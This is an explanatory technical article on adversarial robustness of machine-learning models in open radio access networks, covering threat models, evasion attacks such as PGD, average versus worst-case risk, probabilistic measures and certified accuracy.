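# Average accuracy and certified worst-case robustness in machine-learning models under attack

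## Machine-learning models in mobile networks and the attacks on their inputs

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Developers usually judge a model by how often it is right on a test set, a collection of examples held back from training. This measures accuracy on inputs that arrive by chance, not on inputs chosen by an attacker. Researchers study the difference with attacks, which search for inputs on which a model fails, and with certificates, which are proofs that no such input exists within stated limits. Mobile networks are a good place to study both because many parties can influence the data that the networks' models receive, and researchers have attacked several of these models and computed certificates for a few.

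### Models and test sets

A trained model is a function that takes an input x, usually a list of numbers, and returns an output f(x). In a mobile network, the list might hold the signal strength, throughput and error rate of one phone's connection.

A classifier returns one label from a fixed set, such as "jammer present" or "no jammer". Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score, so they make an error when a wrong label scores higher than the right one. A regression model returns a quantity, such as the load on a cell (the area that one base-station transmitter covers) over the next hour. Its output counts as right if it is within some tolerance of the true value. A control policy returns an action, such as a transmit power, for the current state of the network. Engineers often obtain policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program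 tries actions in an environment and adjusts itself to collect more reward. A policy's mistakes can compound, because each action changes the state in which it chooses the next one.

Real systems chain these together. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data in open mobile networks, describes an energy-saving program that forecasts how busy each cell will be and then switches cells on or off. A small error in the forecast does harm only when it pushes the forecast across the switching threshold.

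Statisticians treat a test set as a random sample from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. On that assumption, the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right, estimates the chance that it will be right on the next input. The assumption can fail even without an attacker. Mayhoub and colleagues note that models trained on old traffic records degrade quickly once new services or new encryption methods appear. An attacker violates the assumption more thoroughly. A model with 99% clean accuracy still fails on some inputs, including many that no test set would contain, and the attacker needs only one that can be reached by altering the current input.

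### What an attacker can change

An adversarial input is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, write it as x + δ, where x is the original input and δ (delta) is the change. In a general attack, the model's output f(x + δ) only has to differ from f(x), while in a targeted attack it must be one the attacker chose beforehand. Both attacks must keep the change small, which the paper writes as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of δ may not exceed a budget ε (epsilon). The perturbation set contains all the changes that an analyst assumes the attacker can make. Under this kind of budget, it is a ball of radius ε.

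The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure size. For example, a toy classifier receives two numbers about a radio link, signal quality and error rate, both scaled from 0 to 1. It returns "jammed" if the error rate exceeds the signal quality and "clear" otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.1) it returns "clear". An attacker who adds δ = (−0.3, +0.4) changes the input to (0.3, 0.5), and the output flips to "jammed". The l2 norm of δ is its straight-line length, √((−0.3)² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, here 0.4.

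With a budget of ε = 0.3 under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can move both numbers by 0.3 at once, to (0.3, 0.4), which flips the label. Under the l2 norm, the same budget is too small to flip it, because the nearest point where the two numbers are equal is (0.35, 0.35), about 0.354 away. The model is therefore robust at this input under the l2 norm but not under the l-infinity norm. With two inputs, the l-infinity ball is a square and the l2 ball is the disc that fits inside it. With d inputs, the corners of the l-infinity ball lie ε√d from the centre, so the difference grows with d. One traffic classifier in the survey by Mayhoub and colleagues takes 17 measurements, which puts the corners a little over 4ε from the centre.

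Each norm suits some attackers better than others. The energy of a sampled radio signal is the sum of the squares of its samples, so a cap on the power received from a hostile transmitter is a cap on an l2 norm. An l-infinity limit fits an attacker who edits stored measurements and must keep each one close to its true value to pass a plausibility check. Neither norm means much unless all the measurements are on a common scale, because a change of 1 is trivial for throughput in kilobits per second but enormous for an error rate.

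In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), the attacker swaps characters in the network's control messages for other Unicode characters that look almost the same. This perturbation set is not a ball, and no ε describes it very well, so the analyst has to list the permitted substitutions.

### What an attacker knows, and when the attack happens

The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which sets out the assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides attackers into three groups by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and can at most send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, which are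 the numbers set by training. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) compares what different potential attackers can know about a machine-learning model in a mobile network. Phone owners are among those who know least. They know roughly what the model is for and experience the effects of its decisions, for example when the network moves their phone to another cell. A software developer who controls the machine on which a model runs can learn the model's settings and read its scores. A supplier of the underlying hardware can access everything about the model, including its training data.

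Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. An attacker who can record inputs and the resulting labels can train a copy, compute perturbations on it with white-box methods and apply them to the original. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Gajjar and colleagues built their attack this way and degraded both of the network applications they targeted. A certificate covers every change in the perturbation set, so its guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows. The set must still include the changes an attacker could make, because the guarantee does not extend beyond it.

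The attacks discussed here happen at run time, when the attacker alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. NIST calls this evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself beforehand. Poisoning needs other defences and is not covered here. Telecommunications papers also use "poisoning" for run-time attacks. Gajjar and colleagues describe their run-time attack as data poisoning through access to inference data, and Mayhoub and colleagues use "KPM poisoning" for feeding false performance measurements to a model already in operation. In practice, an attack can be both evasion and poisoning, because a network that stores its measurements and retrains on them will also train on the false ones.

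### The open radio access network

A radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations and controllers that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. For decades, each operator bought most of its RAN from a single supplier, whose parts worked only with each other. In 2018 AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance to standardise the connections between parts, so that equipment from different suppliers would work together. The European standards body ETSI now publishes the alliance's specifications.

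The open design splits the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit that schedules transmissions, and a central unit that manages connections. Two controllers steer these units. The near-real-time controller collects measurements from the distributed and central units, sends commands back, and hosts programs called xApps. The non-real-time controller belongs to the operator's management system, has a view of the whole network, and hosts programs called rApps, whose tasks include setting policies for the near-real-time controller. Third parties can write both xApps and rApps.

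According to ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), control through the non-real-time controller typically takes 1 second or more, and control through the near-real-time controller takes on the order of 10 milliseconds or more. Mayhoub and colleagues put the upper limit for xApps at 1 second. The base-station units handle faster decisions, such as which phone transmits next, in under 10 milliseconds. Researchers have proposed another type of program, the dApp, to run models in these units.

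These time limits apply to attackers as well as defenders. Gajjar and colleagues found that computing a new perturbation for every input takes too long when attacking an xApp, so they prepared in advance a single perturbation that works on most inputs. A defender who wants to check each input before the model uses it has to do so within the same fraction of a second.

The near-real-time controller also contains a shared data layer, a fast common database in which xApps store and look up the state of the network (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026, *ML-Enabled Open RAN*). This layer matters for security because one xApp may read as its input what another has written there.

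### Who can reach which inputs

Phones supply much of the models' input data. The base station transmits known reference signals, and the phone measures how they arrive and reports channel state information (CSI), the measured condition of the radio link between the two. The phone also reports how much data it has waiting to send. The owner of a hacked phone can falsify its reports but not those of other phones. His perturbation set is therefore unusual, because he can change only a few entries of the input but can change each by as much as the report format allows. One phone sending false reports among hundreds has little effect on a model that works from averages over a whole cell, so Mayhoub and colleagues discuss botnets of compromised phones.

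An attacker with a nearby transmitter needs no account or software on the network. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) lists jamming of the reference, synchronisation and control signals among the threats to 5G radio, along with spoofing of the channel that broadcasts a cell's presence. The attacker adds a signal to whatever the antenna receives, but walls, distance and movement change that signal on the way, so the attacker cannot set the model's inputs to exact values.

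The third route is through another app. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* assumes a malicious xApp with read and write access to the shared data layer, on the grounds that databases in open networks lack robust authentication. The written rules are stricter than this suggests. Gajjar and colleagues reviewed the O-RAN Alliance's security requirements, which require the controller to authenticate an xApp before it reaches the shared data and to restrict each app according to its role. They also list ways these controls fail: roles that grant write access when an app only needs to read, passwords left in the code of community-written controller software, and malicious code that stays dormant until the operator has approved the app. Most controllers do not monitor what an app does after approval. Some attacks also break no access rule. For example, an rApp whose job is to clean and combine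 performance figures for other rApps can alter those figures slightly before passing them on.

The table lists the main uses of models and, for each use, the people and programs that could alter the model's inputs. Most of the uses come from the survey by Mayhoub and colleagues.

| Task | Kind of model | Typical inputs | Where it runs | Who can alter the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signal types and interference | Classifier | Radio samples, images of the spectrum, performance measurements | Base-station units, xApp | Nearby transmitter; another app, if the data pass through the shared layer |
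| Choosing antenna beams and transmit power | Regression model or control policy | CSI, number of users | Base-station units, xApp | Phone that reports CSI; transmitter that disturbs the reference signals |
| Scheduling users and dividing capacity | Control policy | Channel quality, waiting data, share of capacity in use | Base-station units, xApp, rApp | Phone; another app; compromised base-station unit |
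| Forecasting traffic | Regression model | Past load and user counts | rApp | rApp that prepares the figures; many phones creating false demand |
| Detecting intrusions | Classifier or anomaly detector | Control messages, traffic flows, measurements | Base-station units, xApp | The intruder, through his own traffic; another xApp |
| Translating an operator's written intent into settings | Language model | The operator's text, logs, measurements, reference documents | Management system, rApp, xApp | Anyone able to write to the logs or documents; another app |

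Intrusion detection is unusual because the model examines the attacker's own behaviour, so the attacker always controls part of the input. Intent translation is unusual because its input is text. An operator might write that a factory's connections must stay fast even if home users slow down, and a language model turns this into configuration changes. The perturbation set therefore consists of insertions and rewordings, which l2 or l-infinity balls describe poorly. Some designers keep a check between the model and the network. One threat-response system in the survey carries out its language model's plans only after a person has approved them.

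The damage from a wrong output depends on what the network does with it. Habler and colleagues describe an attack on a model that predicts service quality, in which the attacker makes one cell look best for everybody, so the network sends every user there and overloads it. Gajjar and colleagues consider a power-saving rApp that switches off extra cells at the busiest hour because of a false input. Such failures can interrupt more than phone calls. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, name industrial control and remote healthcare among the uses that will need especially reliable links. Governments treat mobile networks as critical infrastructure partly because of this kind of dependence.

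## Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the measures between them

### Average risk and adversarial risk

Leaving an empty cell switched on wastes some power, while switching off a full one cuts off its users. To reflect such differences, statisticians score each output with a loss ℓ, a number that grows with the seriousness of the error. The average risk of a model f is the loss to expect on an input that arrives by chance:

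average risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here y is the correct output for x, and E means the average over all the pairs (x, y) that the source of the data can produce, each weighted by its probability. To obtain the adversarial risk, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, let an attacker pick the worst change to each input before they take the average:

adversarial risk = E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum over every δ in the perturbation set

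The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the average risk is the error rate, and clean accuracy estimates one minus that rate. The adversarial risk is the probability that at least one permitted perturbation makes the model's output wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every permitted perturbation, and it estimates one minus that probability.

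The toy jamming classifier from the previous section shows how far average and adversarial risk can differ. It returns "clear" when signal quality exceeds the error rate. Suppose four links are clear, and quality exceeds the error rate by 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The classifier gets all four right, so its average risk is 0. An attacker who can move both numbers by 0.3 can shrink each gap by 0.6, which changes the classifier's answer on the first two links and makes the adversarial risk ½.

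The maximum is inside the average because the attacker sees each input before choosing his change. Adversarial risk is also an upper bound on the damage from an attacker who must use the same δ for every input, as Gajjar and colleagues did when they attacked an xApp.

### From a test score to failure under attack

A test score estimates how often a model fails on inputs from the same source as the test set, but an attacker does not draw inputs from that source. A model that almost never fails on inputs from the source can still fail on inputs within the attacker's reach, because the source may hardly ever produce them. High clean accuracy, meaning a low failure rate on the test set, therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate under attack.

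A model that makes 100 errors on 10,000 test inputs has a true error rate within about 0.2 percentage points of 1%, with 95% confidence. A larger test set would narrow that interval, but it would still only estimate the average risk, not the worst-case risk.

A model can have an average risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of 1. In a contrived example, every measurement in a network is rounded to two decimal places, and the model is right at all the rounded values and wrong everywhere between them. It makes no errors on the rounded data, but any attacker who can add a third decimal can always make it wrong. The only relation that always holds between the two risks is that adversarial risk is at least as large as average risk, since the attacker may choose to change nothing.

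No engineer would train such a model on purpose, but adding random noise to the test set can fail to reveal one trained by accident. If a model has failures close to most of its inputs, noise of the same size as the attack should find some of them when each input has two or three dimensions. When each input has a thousand dimensions, the noise usually misses them, and a linear model is enough to show why.

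### A linear model with 1,024 inputs

For example, a classifier might compute its score as a weighted sum of 1,024 numbers, with each weight either +1/32 or −1/32. It labels the input "clear" if the score is positive and "jammed" if it is negative. One input has a score of 5ε, where ε is the most that anyone may add to or subtract from a single number.

A tester tosses a coin for each number and adds or subtracts ε. Each toss moves the score up or down by ε/32, and most of these moves cancel. The variances of all the moves add up to 1,024 × (ε/32)² = ε², so the total change in the score has a standard deviation of ε. The label flips only if the score falls by more than 5ε, or five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. A tester who runs a million trials has roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no failure.

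An attacker who knows the weights subtracts ε from every number with a positive weight and adds ε to every number with a negative one. Every change then lowers the score, so none of them cancel. The score falls by 1,024 × ε/32 = 32ε, from 5ε to −27ε, and the attack works every time. A sixth of the budget on every number would also be enough, as would the full budget on only 161 of them. The tester and the attacker make changes of the same size and differ only in how they choose the signs.

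With n inputs and weights of ±1/√n, coin-toss noise still moves the score by about ε, while the attacker can move it by ε√n. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the number of inputs. In a model with 17 measurements, like the traffic classifier mentioned earlier, the attacker can move the score by only about 4.1ε, so a margin of 5ε would be safe. At a margin of 3ε the attacker succeeds, but coin-toss noise also flips the label about once in 850 trials, so a test with 1,000 trials would probably reveal the weakness. By contrast, if the model reads a 128 × 128-pixel image of the spectrum, the attacker can move the score by 128ε.

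### Accurate classifiers that look stable under noise

Neural networks are not linear, although close to a given input the boundary between two labels may be nearly flat. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, begin with that case. An input lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, and a tester draws perturbations evenly from an l2 ball of radius r around it. They prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

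½ (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

The term in brackets is less than 1 and the exponent grows with the number of inputs n, so the chance shrinks exponentially. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, and noise five times as long as the shortest attack, the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸.

This covers a single input that happens to lie near a boundary. Their next model explains why most inputs might. Two classes of data fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier cuts halfway between the centres. The balls overlap almost completely, which suggests a poor classifier. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so nearly all the data of each class lie at a distance of about ε from the classifier's boundary, on the correct side. Take n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and data spread evenly over the balls. Then the formulas of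 Sutton and colleagues give these values:

- The classifier is wrong on at most about 2 inputs in a million.
- For all but about 2 inputs in a million, some perturbation of length 0.1 flips the label.
- A random perturbation from the ball of radius 0.1 gives a wrong label at most about 3 times in 100,000.

The same model is thus highly accurate, stable under noise and almost totally vulnerable to attack. An attacker can go straight across the boundary by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The proofs for this model assume that no region holds far more than its share of the data, an assumption that real measurements may well violate. A more general version in the same paper drops that assumption and allows curved boundaries, but its formulas are harder to evaluate.

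Sutton and colleagues cut a ball in half and gave each half its own label. When the halves touch, random noise flips labels at a rate that does not vanish as n grows. When they pull the halves apart, the rate falls towards zero, yet an attack only slightly longer than the distance from each half to the boundary still works on almost every input. Counterintuitively, the gap makes this weakness harder to detect by testing with noise, because it protects the model against noise.

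For the experiments, they split three sets of images into pairs of classes and trained a separate network for each pair. They attacked every image, recorded the length of the shortest successful attack they found, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times that length. They also tested two existing networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The table gives their results on test images. In the noise columns, an image counts as flipped if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed its label, and the percentages are out of the images that the attack could flip.

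| Images | Numbers per image | Clean accuracy | Flipped by attack | Flipped by noise, 2 times the radius | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
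| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Sutton (2024) gave counts for single images in a later talk, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* For a picture of an aeroplane, 4 of 2,000 random perturbations caused an error. For a picture of a cat, the figure was only 83, even though the noise changed some pixels by 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

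The experiments match the theory on the direction of the effect but not its size. If the boundaries were flat, 2,000 trials of random noise at five times the attack's length would essentially never succeed on a CIFAR-10 image. They succeeded on 2.6% of the images, so real boundaries must bend. Noise of that length still misses the great majority of failures. Training on noisy images substantially reduced accuracy and left the networks about as easy to attack.

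Sutton and colleagues conclude that detecting or certifying robustness with random noise requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is convincing for detection, but it is less clearly a problem for randomized smoothing, which they also cite, because smoothing certifies a majority vote of the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not the model itself.

### Repeated attempts and shared failures

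A low failure rate per input can also be misleading, because failures may still be frequent over time. If each attempt fails with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An xApp that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 in 100 seconds. Even the linear example's failure rate of 3 in 10 million would produce about one failure every four days if fresh noise arrived ten times a second and the margin stayed the same.

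The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A fixed model returns the same output for the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by sending one input 1,000 times. And if the 0.1% consists of a few inputs that always fail among many that never do, repeated attempts around one of the inputs that never fail achieve nothing.

Dependence can also make matters much worse. In the linear example the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so the attacker can compute it once and use it to flip every "clear" input whose score is below 32ε. Sutton and colleagues prove something similar for their two-ball model. In high dimensions, a perturbation that pushes one input well past the boundary will almost certainly do the same to another input of that class. This undermines a common reassurance for network operators, that neighbouring cells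 are unlikely to fail together. Suppose ten neighbouring cells run the same model and each errs 1% of the time by chance. If the errors were independent, all ten would err at once with probability 1 in 10²⁰. With one reusable perturbation, an attacker who reaches all ten cells can make them fail in the same second.

### From the mean to the maximum

Several groups have proposed measures that lie between the average and the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both on one scale. They choose a number q of at least 1, raise the loss of each perturbation to the power q, average over all perturbations and take the q-th root:

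(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q)

When q = 1, the measure is the mean loss under random perturbations. As q grows, large losses dominate, and the measure approaches the maximum loss. Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely perturbations cause a loss of 0.1 and the other causes a loss of 10. The measure is then about 0.11 for q = 1, 0.33 for q = 2, 5.0 for q = 10 and 9.3 for q = 100.

For large q the value depends on a few rare perturbations, which random sampling tends to miss. Rice and colleagues therefore use a sampler that starts with random perturbations and moves gradually towards those with high loss. For a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, with q = 1,000, random sampling gave an estimate of 1.2 from 500 samples, and their sampler gave 5.0. A direct attack on the same network reached an average loss of 18.1.

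The choice of q can change which network ranks higher. At q = 1, the ordinary network had a lower loss than a network trained on attacked images (0.45 against 0.73), but at q = 100 its loss was higher (2.7 against 0.74). Someone has to choose a q that suits the application, and Robey and colleagues object that no particular value has a clear meaning in terms of robustness.

### Robustness to all but a small share of perturbations

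Robey and colleagues use a parameter that is easier to interpret, a tolerance ρ (rho). They choose a distribution over the perturbation set, such as the uniform one, and call a model probabilistically robust at an input if it is right for all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations from that distribution. With ρ = 0.01, the model may be wrong on 1% of them. To train such a model, they sample perturbations of each training input and reduce the average loss over the fraction ρ with the highest loss.

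Their concern is that adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs, gives up accuracy to guard against very rare perturbations. For a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes of data, they prove that the extra risk from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of input features d grows if the tolerance is above zero, but does not shrink if the tolerance is zero.

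The linear example suggests why the requirement is so easy to meet in high dimensions. A margin of about 2.3ε is enough to keep failures below 1% against coin-toss noise, while the model needs a margin of 32ε against the attacker. Because the margin for noise is so much smaller, meeting the requirement gives little protection against an attacker.

Their own results on CIFAR-10 bear this out, with changes of up to 8/255 of the range of each pixel:

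| Training method | Clean accuracy | Probabilistically robust at ρ = 0.01 | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after a given attack. Of the three models, the one that tolerated random perturbations best did worst under attack. Adversarial training, however, also raised the probabilistic measure by about three points over ordinary training. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 13 training methods, likewise reports that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product.

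### Estimating and proving rare failure rates

Both measures above need a way to deal with failures too rare for plain sampling. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, split one very small probability into a chain of larger ones. They give each perturbed input a number that says how close the model is to failing, and then proceed as follows:

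1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and find the level that only the 10% closest to failure exceed.
2. Discard the rest, copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy about at random without letting it drop below that level.
3. Find the level that 10% of the new set exceed, and repeat until the level reaches actual failure.
4. Multiply the shares together.

A failure probability of 3 in 10 million, as in the linear example, would take six rounds at 10% and a seventh at about 30%.

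One test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of 500 stated properties of the network could fail and the other 328 could not. Plain random sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no failure for 8 of the 172. The splitting method found a failure for all 172, usually in about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. When the splitting method finds no failure, it stops once its running estimate of the failure probability drops below a threshold, so users learn only that the true probability is probably below that threshold.

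Webb and colleagues acknowledge that if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. They also acknowledge that their method can miss failures that occupy too small a share of the perturbation set.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes bounds on the failure probability that are certain rather than probable. Its algorithm divides the input space into boxes and computes guaranteed limits on the network's output over each box. These limits show that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The algorithm splits the undecided boxes and repeats the calculation. If the safe boxes hold 97% of the probability, the unsafe ones 1% and the undecided ones 2%, the failure probability is between 1% and 3%. Further splitting narrows the range.

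On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program. Such networks have few inputs, but *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

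Exact verification makes the failure rate more certain, but it still measures a rate. In the linear example, a proof that the model fails on exactly 3 in 10 million perturbations would be correct, but the model would remain just as vulnerable to attack. Only a proof that the rate is zero would prove robustness, provided that the distribution gives some weight to every region the attacker can reach.

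### What zero failures in n trials establishes

Engineers often run n random trials and see no failure. They can then say, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ if the failure rate is p, and that chance equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. The limit is 0.15% for 2,000 trials and 3 in a million for a million trials.

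That limit holds only for the distribution they sampled. The 1,024 inputs in the earlier example might form 64 groups of 16, with weights of the same sign within each group. If the noise moves all 16 numbers in a group together, each group shifts the score by ε/2, and the 64 shifts add up to a typical movement of 4ε instead of ε. The label then flips roughly one time in ten, although each number still moves by exactly ε. A tester who had seen no flips in a million trials with independent noise would have had no warning of this. Disturbances on a radio link tend to affect neighbouring frequencies and successive moments together, so independent noise is a doubtful model of them even without an attack. For cases where the distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk.

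A probabilistic measure is the right one for natural disturbance if the assumed distribution is realistic, because thermal noise, fading and rounding errors are not chosen to make the model fail. An operator who knows that a model fails on 1 in 100,000 disturbed inputs can work out how many wrong handovers to expect per day and decide whether that is acceptable. Requiring the model to handle every conceivable disturbance correctly would be wasteful.

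Average accuracy is nearly useless for judging a model against an attacker who chooses the perturbation. Some attackers control only part of it. The owner of a nearby transmitter, for example, controls the signal they send but not how it arrives. The natural measure for this attacker takes the worst case over the signals they could send and the average over the conditions they cannot control.

### Why the CLEVER score is not a certificate

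The measures so far describe how common failures are. Another measure is the distance from an input to the nearest failure. Let the margin g(x) be the score of the model's chosen label minus the score of a rival label, so that the model can switch to the rival only if g falls to zero. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest ratio of change in g to change in the input. The model then cannot switch to the rival within a distance of g(x)/L from x.

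In the linear example, L is 32 for changes measured in the l-infinity norm, so the safe distance is 5ε/32. This is about a sixth of the budget, the same amount that the attacker needed. In the l2 norm, L is 1 and the safe distance is 5ε.

A neural network's steepness varies from place to place, so one needs its maximum over a region. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the maximum near the input gives a valid safe distance. This maximum is hard to find, so the paper estimates it by measuring the gradient at many random points near the input and applying extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for predicting the largest value from a sample. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the CLEVER score.

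The theorem needs the true maximum or something larger. If the estimate is too low, the score overstates the safe distance, which is the more dangerous error. Random points can easily miss the steepest place, so CLEVER has the same weakness as testing with noise. Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

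Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves nearly as before and is about as easy to attack. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at nearly every random point, and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. The theorem does not cover functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very short, steep ramps. The theorem then applies, but random points still almost never land on a ramp.

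The inventors replied within months in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know about the staircase function and can ignore it when they compute gradients. When they did so for an image network with coarsely rounded inputs, the score did not rise, and for the attacks most likely to succeed it fell from 0.14 to 0.10. They also found that average scores stayed below the lengths of actual attacks, as a lower bound should.

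This answers the staircase example but not Goodfellow's wider point. Numerical rounding or saturated units in the network can also flatten gradients, and a good score gives the designer no sign of this. Scores smaller than the perturbations found by known attacks are consistent with a valid lower bound but don't prove one, because a better attack might need a smaller perturbation. Weng and colleagues still call CLEVER an "estimated lower bound". It can be useful for comparing networks, but it isn't a certificate because it has neither a proven limit on L nor the known probability of error that a sampling-based certificate needs.

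### Certified, robust and attacked accuracy

Robust accuracy usually takes too much computation to find exactly, but testers can measure a lower and an upper bound on it. Suppose a team tests a jamming classifier on 1,000 inputs with a fixed perturbation set. The classifier labels 960 correctly when they are unaltered. The team attacks those 960 and succeeds on 260, which leaves 700. It then runs a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the label, and obtains proofs for 550 of the 700. The remaining 150 have neither a successful attack nor a proof, so robust accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is between 55% and 70%.

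certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

55% ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 70%

The left-hand inequality holds if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. Every certified input is then robust, though some robust inputs may lack a proof. The right-hand inequality holds because a successful attack proves that an input is not robust, while a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. Both accuracies must refer to the same model, inputs and perturbation set. For example, a certified accuracy for ε = 0.1 and an attacked accuracy for ε = 0.3 bound different quantities.

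Further attacks or verification can settle whether each of the 150 undecided inputs is robust. A stronger attack might change the model's prediction on 60 of them and lower the upper limit to 64%. A more precise verifier might prove another 50 robust and raise the lower limit to 60%. A complete verifier, which always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time, would settle all 150 and make the two limits equal. A paper that reports only one limit counts all the undecided inputs the same way, as robust if it reports 70% and as failures if it reports 55%.

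Probabilistic measures give an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an input that is robust to every perturbation passes any random test. The share of inputs that pass is often far above the robust accuracy. In the results of Robey and colleagues, it was 88.6% for a model whose robust accuracy could not exceed 0.7%. Webb and colleagues likewise described their estimate as an upper limit on the share of robust inputs and certificates as giving a lower limit. A CLEVER score is neither an upper nor a lower limit, because it can be too high or too low.

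The limits of 55% and 70% apply to these 1,000 inputs. As estimates for all inputs the classifier might receive, they each have a sampling error of about 3 percentage points and depend on the attacker starting from ordinary traffic like that in the test set.

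## Robustness measured by attack, with results from mobile networks

Testing a model with an attack gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, such as the 70% in the jamming classifier example. The better the attack searches the perturbation set, the closer this bound is to the true value.

### How an attack searches

No attacker can try every perturbation. Even if each of 17 measurements could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 3,000 years. Most attacks follow the gradient instead, because it shows which measurements to raise and which to lower.

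The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb the loss, not to descend. For an l-infinity ball of radius ε, it works as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
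4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the allowed number of steps runs out.

In symbols, each round computes

x_new = P(x + α · sign(∇ℓ))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, "sign" keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, and P is the correction in step 4, called a projection.

In the toy jamming classifier, PGD with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1 starts at the "clear" input (0.6, 0.1) and moves to (0.5, 0.2), then (0.4, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.4), where the label flips to "jammed". A fourth step would lead to (0.2, 0.5), and the projection would bring the point back to (0.3, 0.4).

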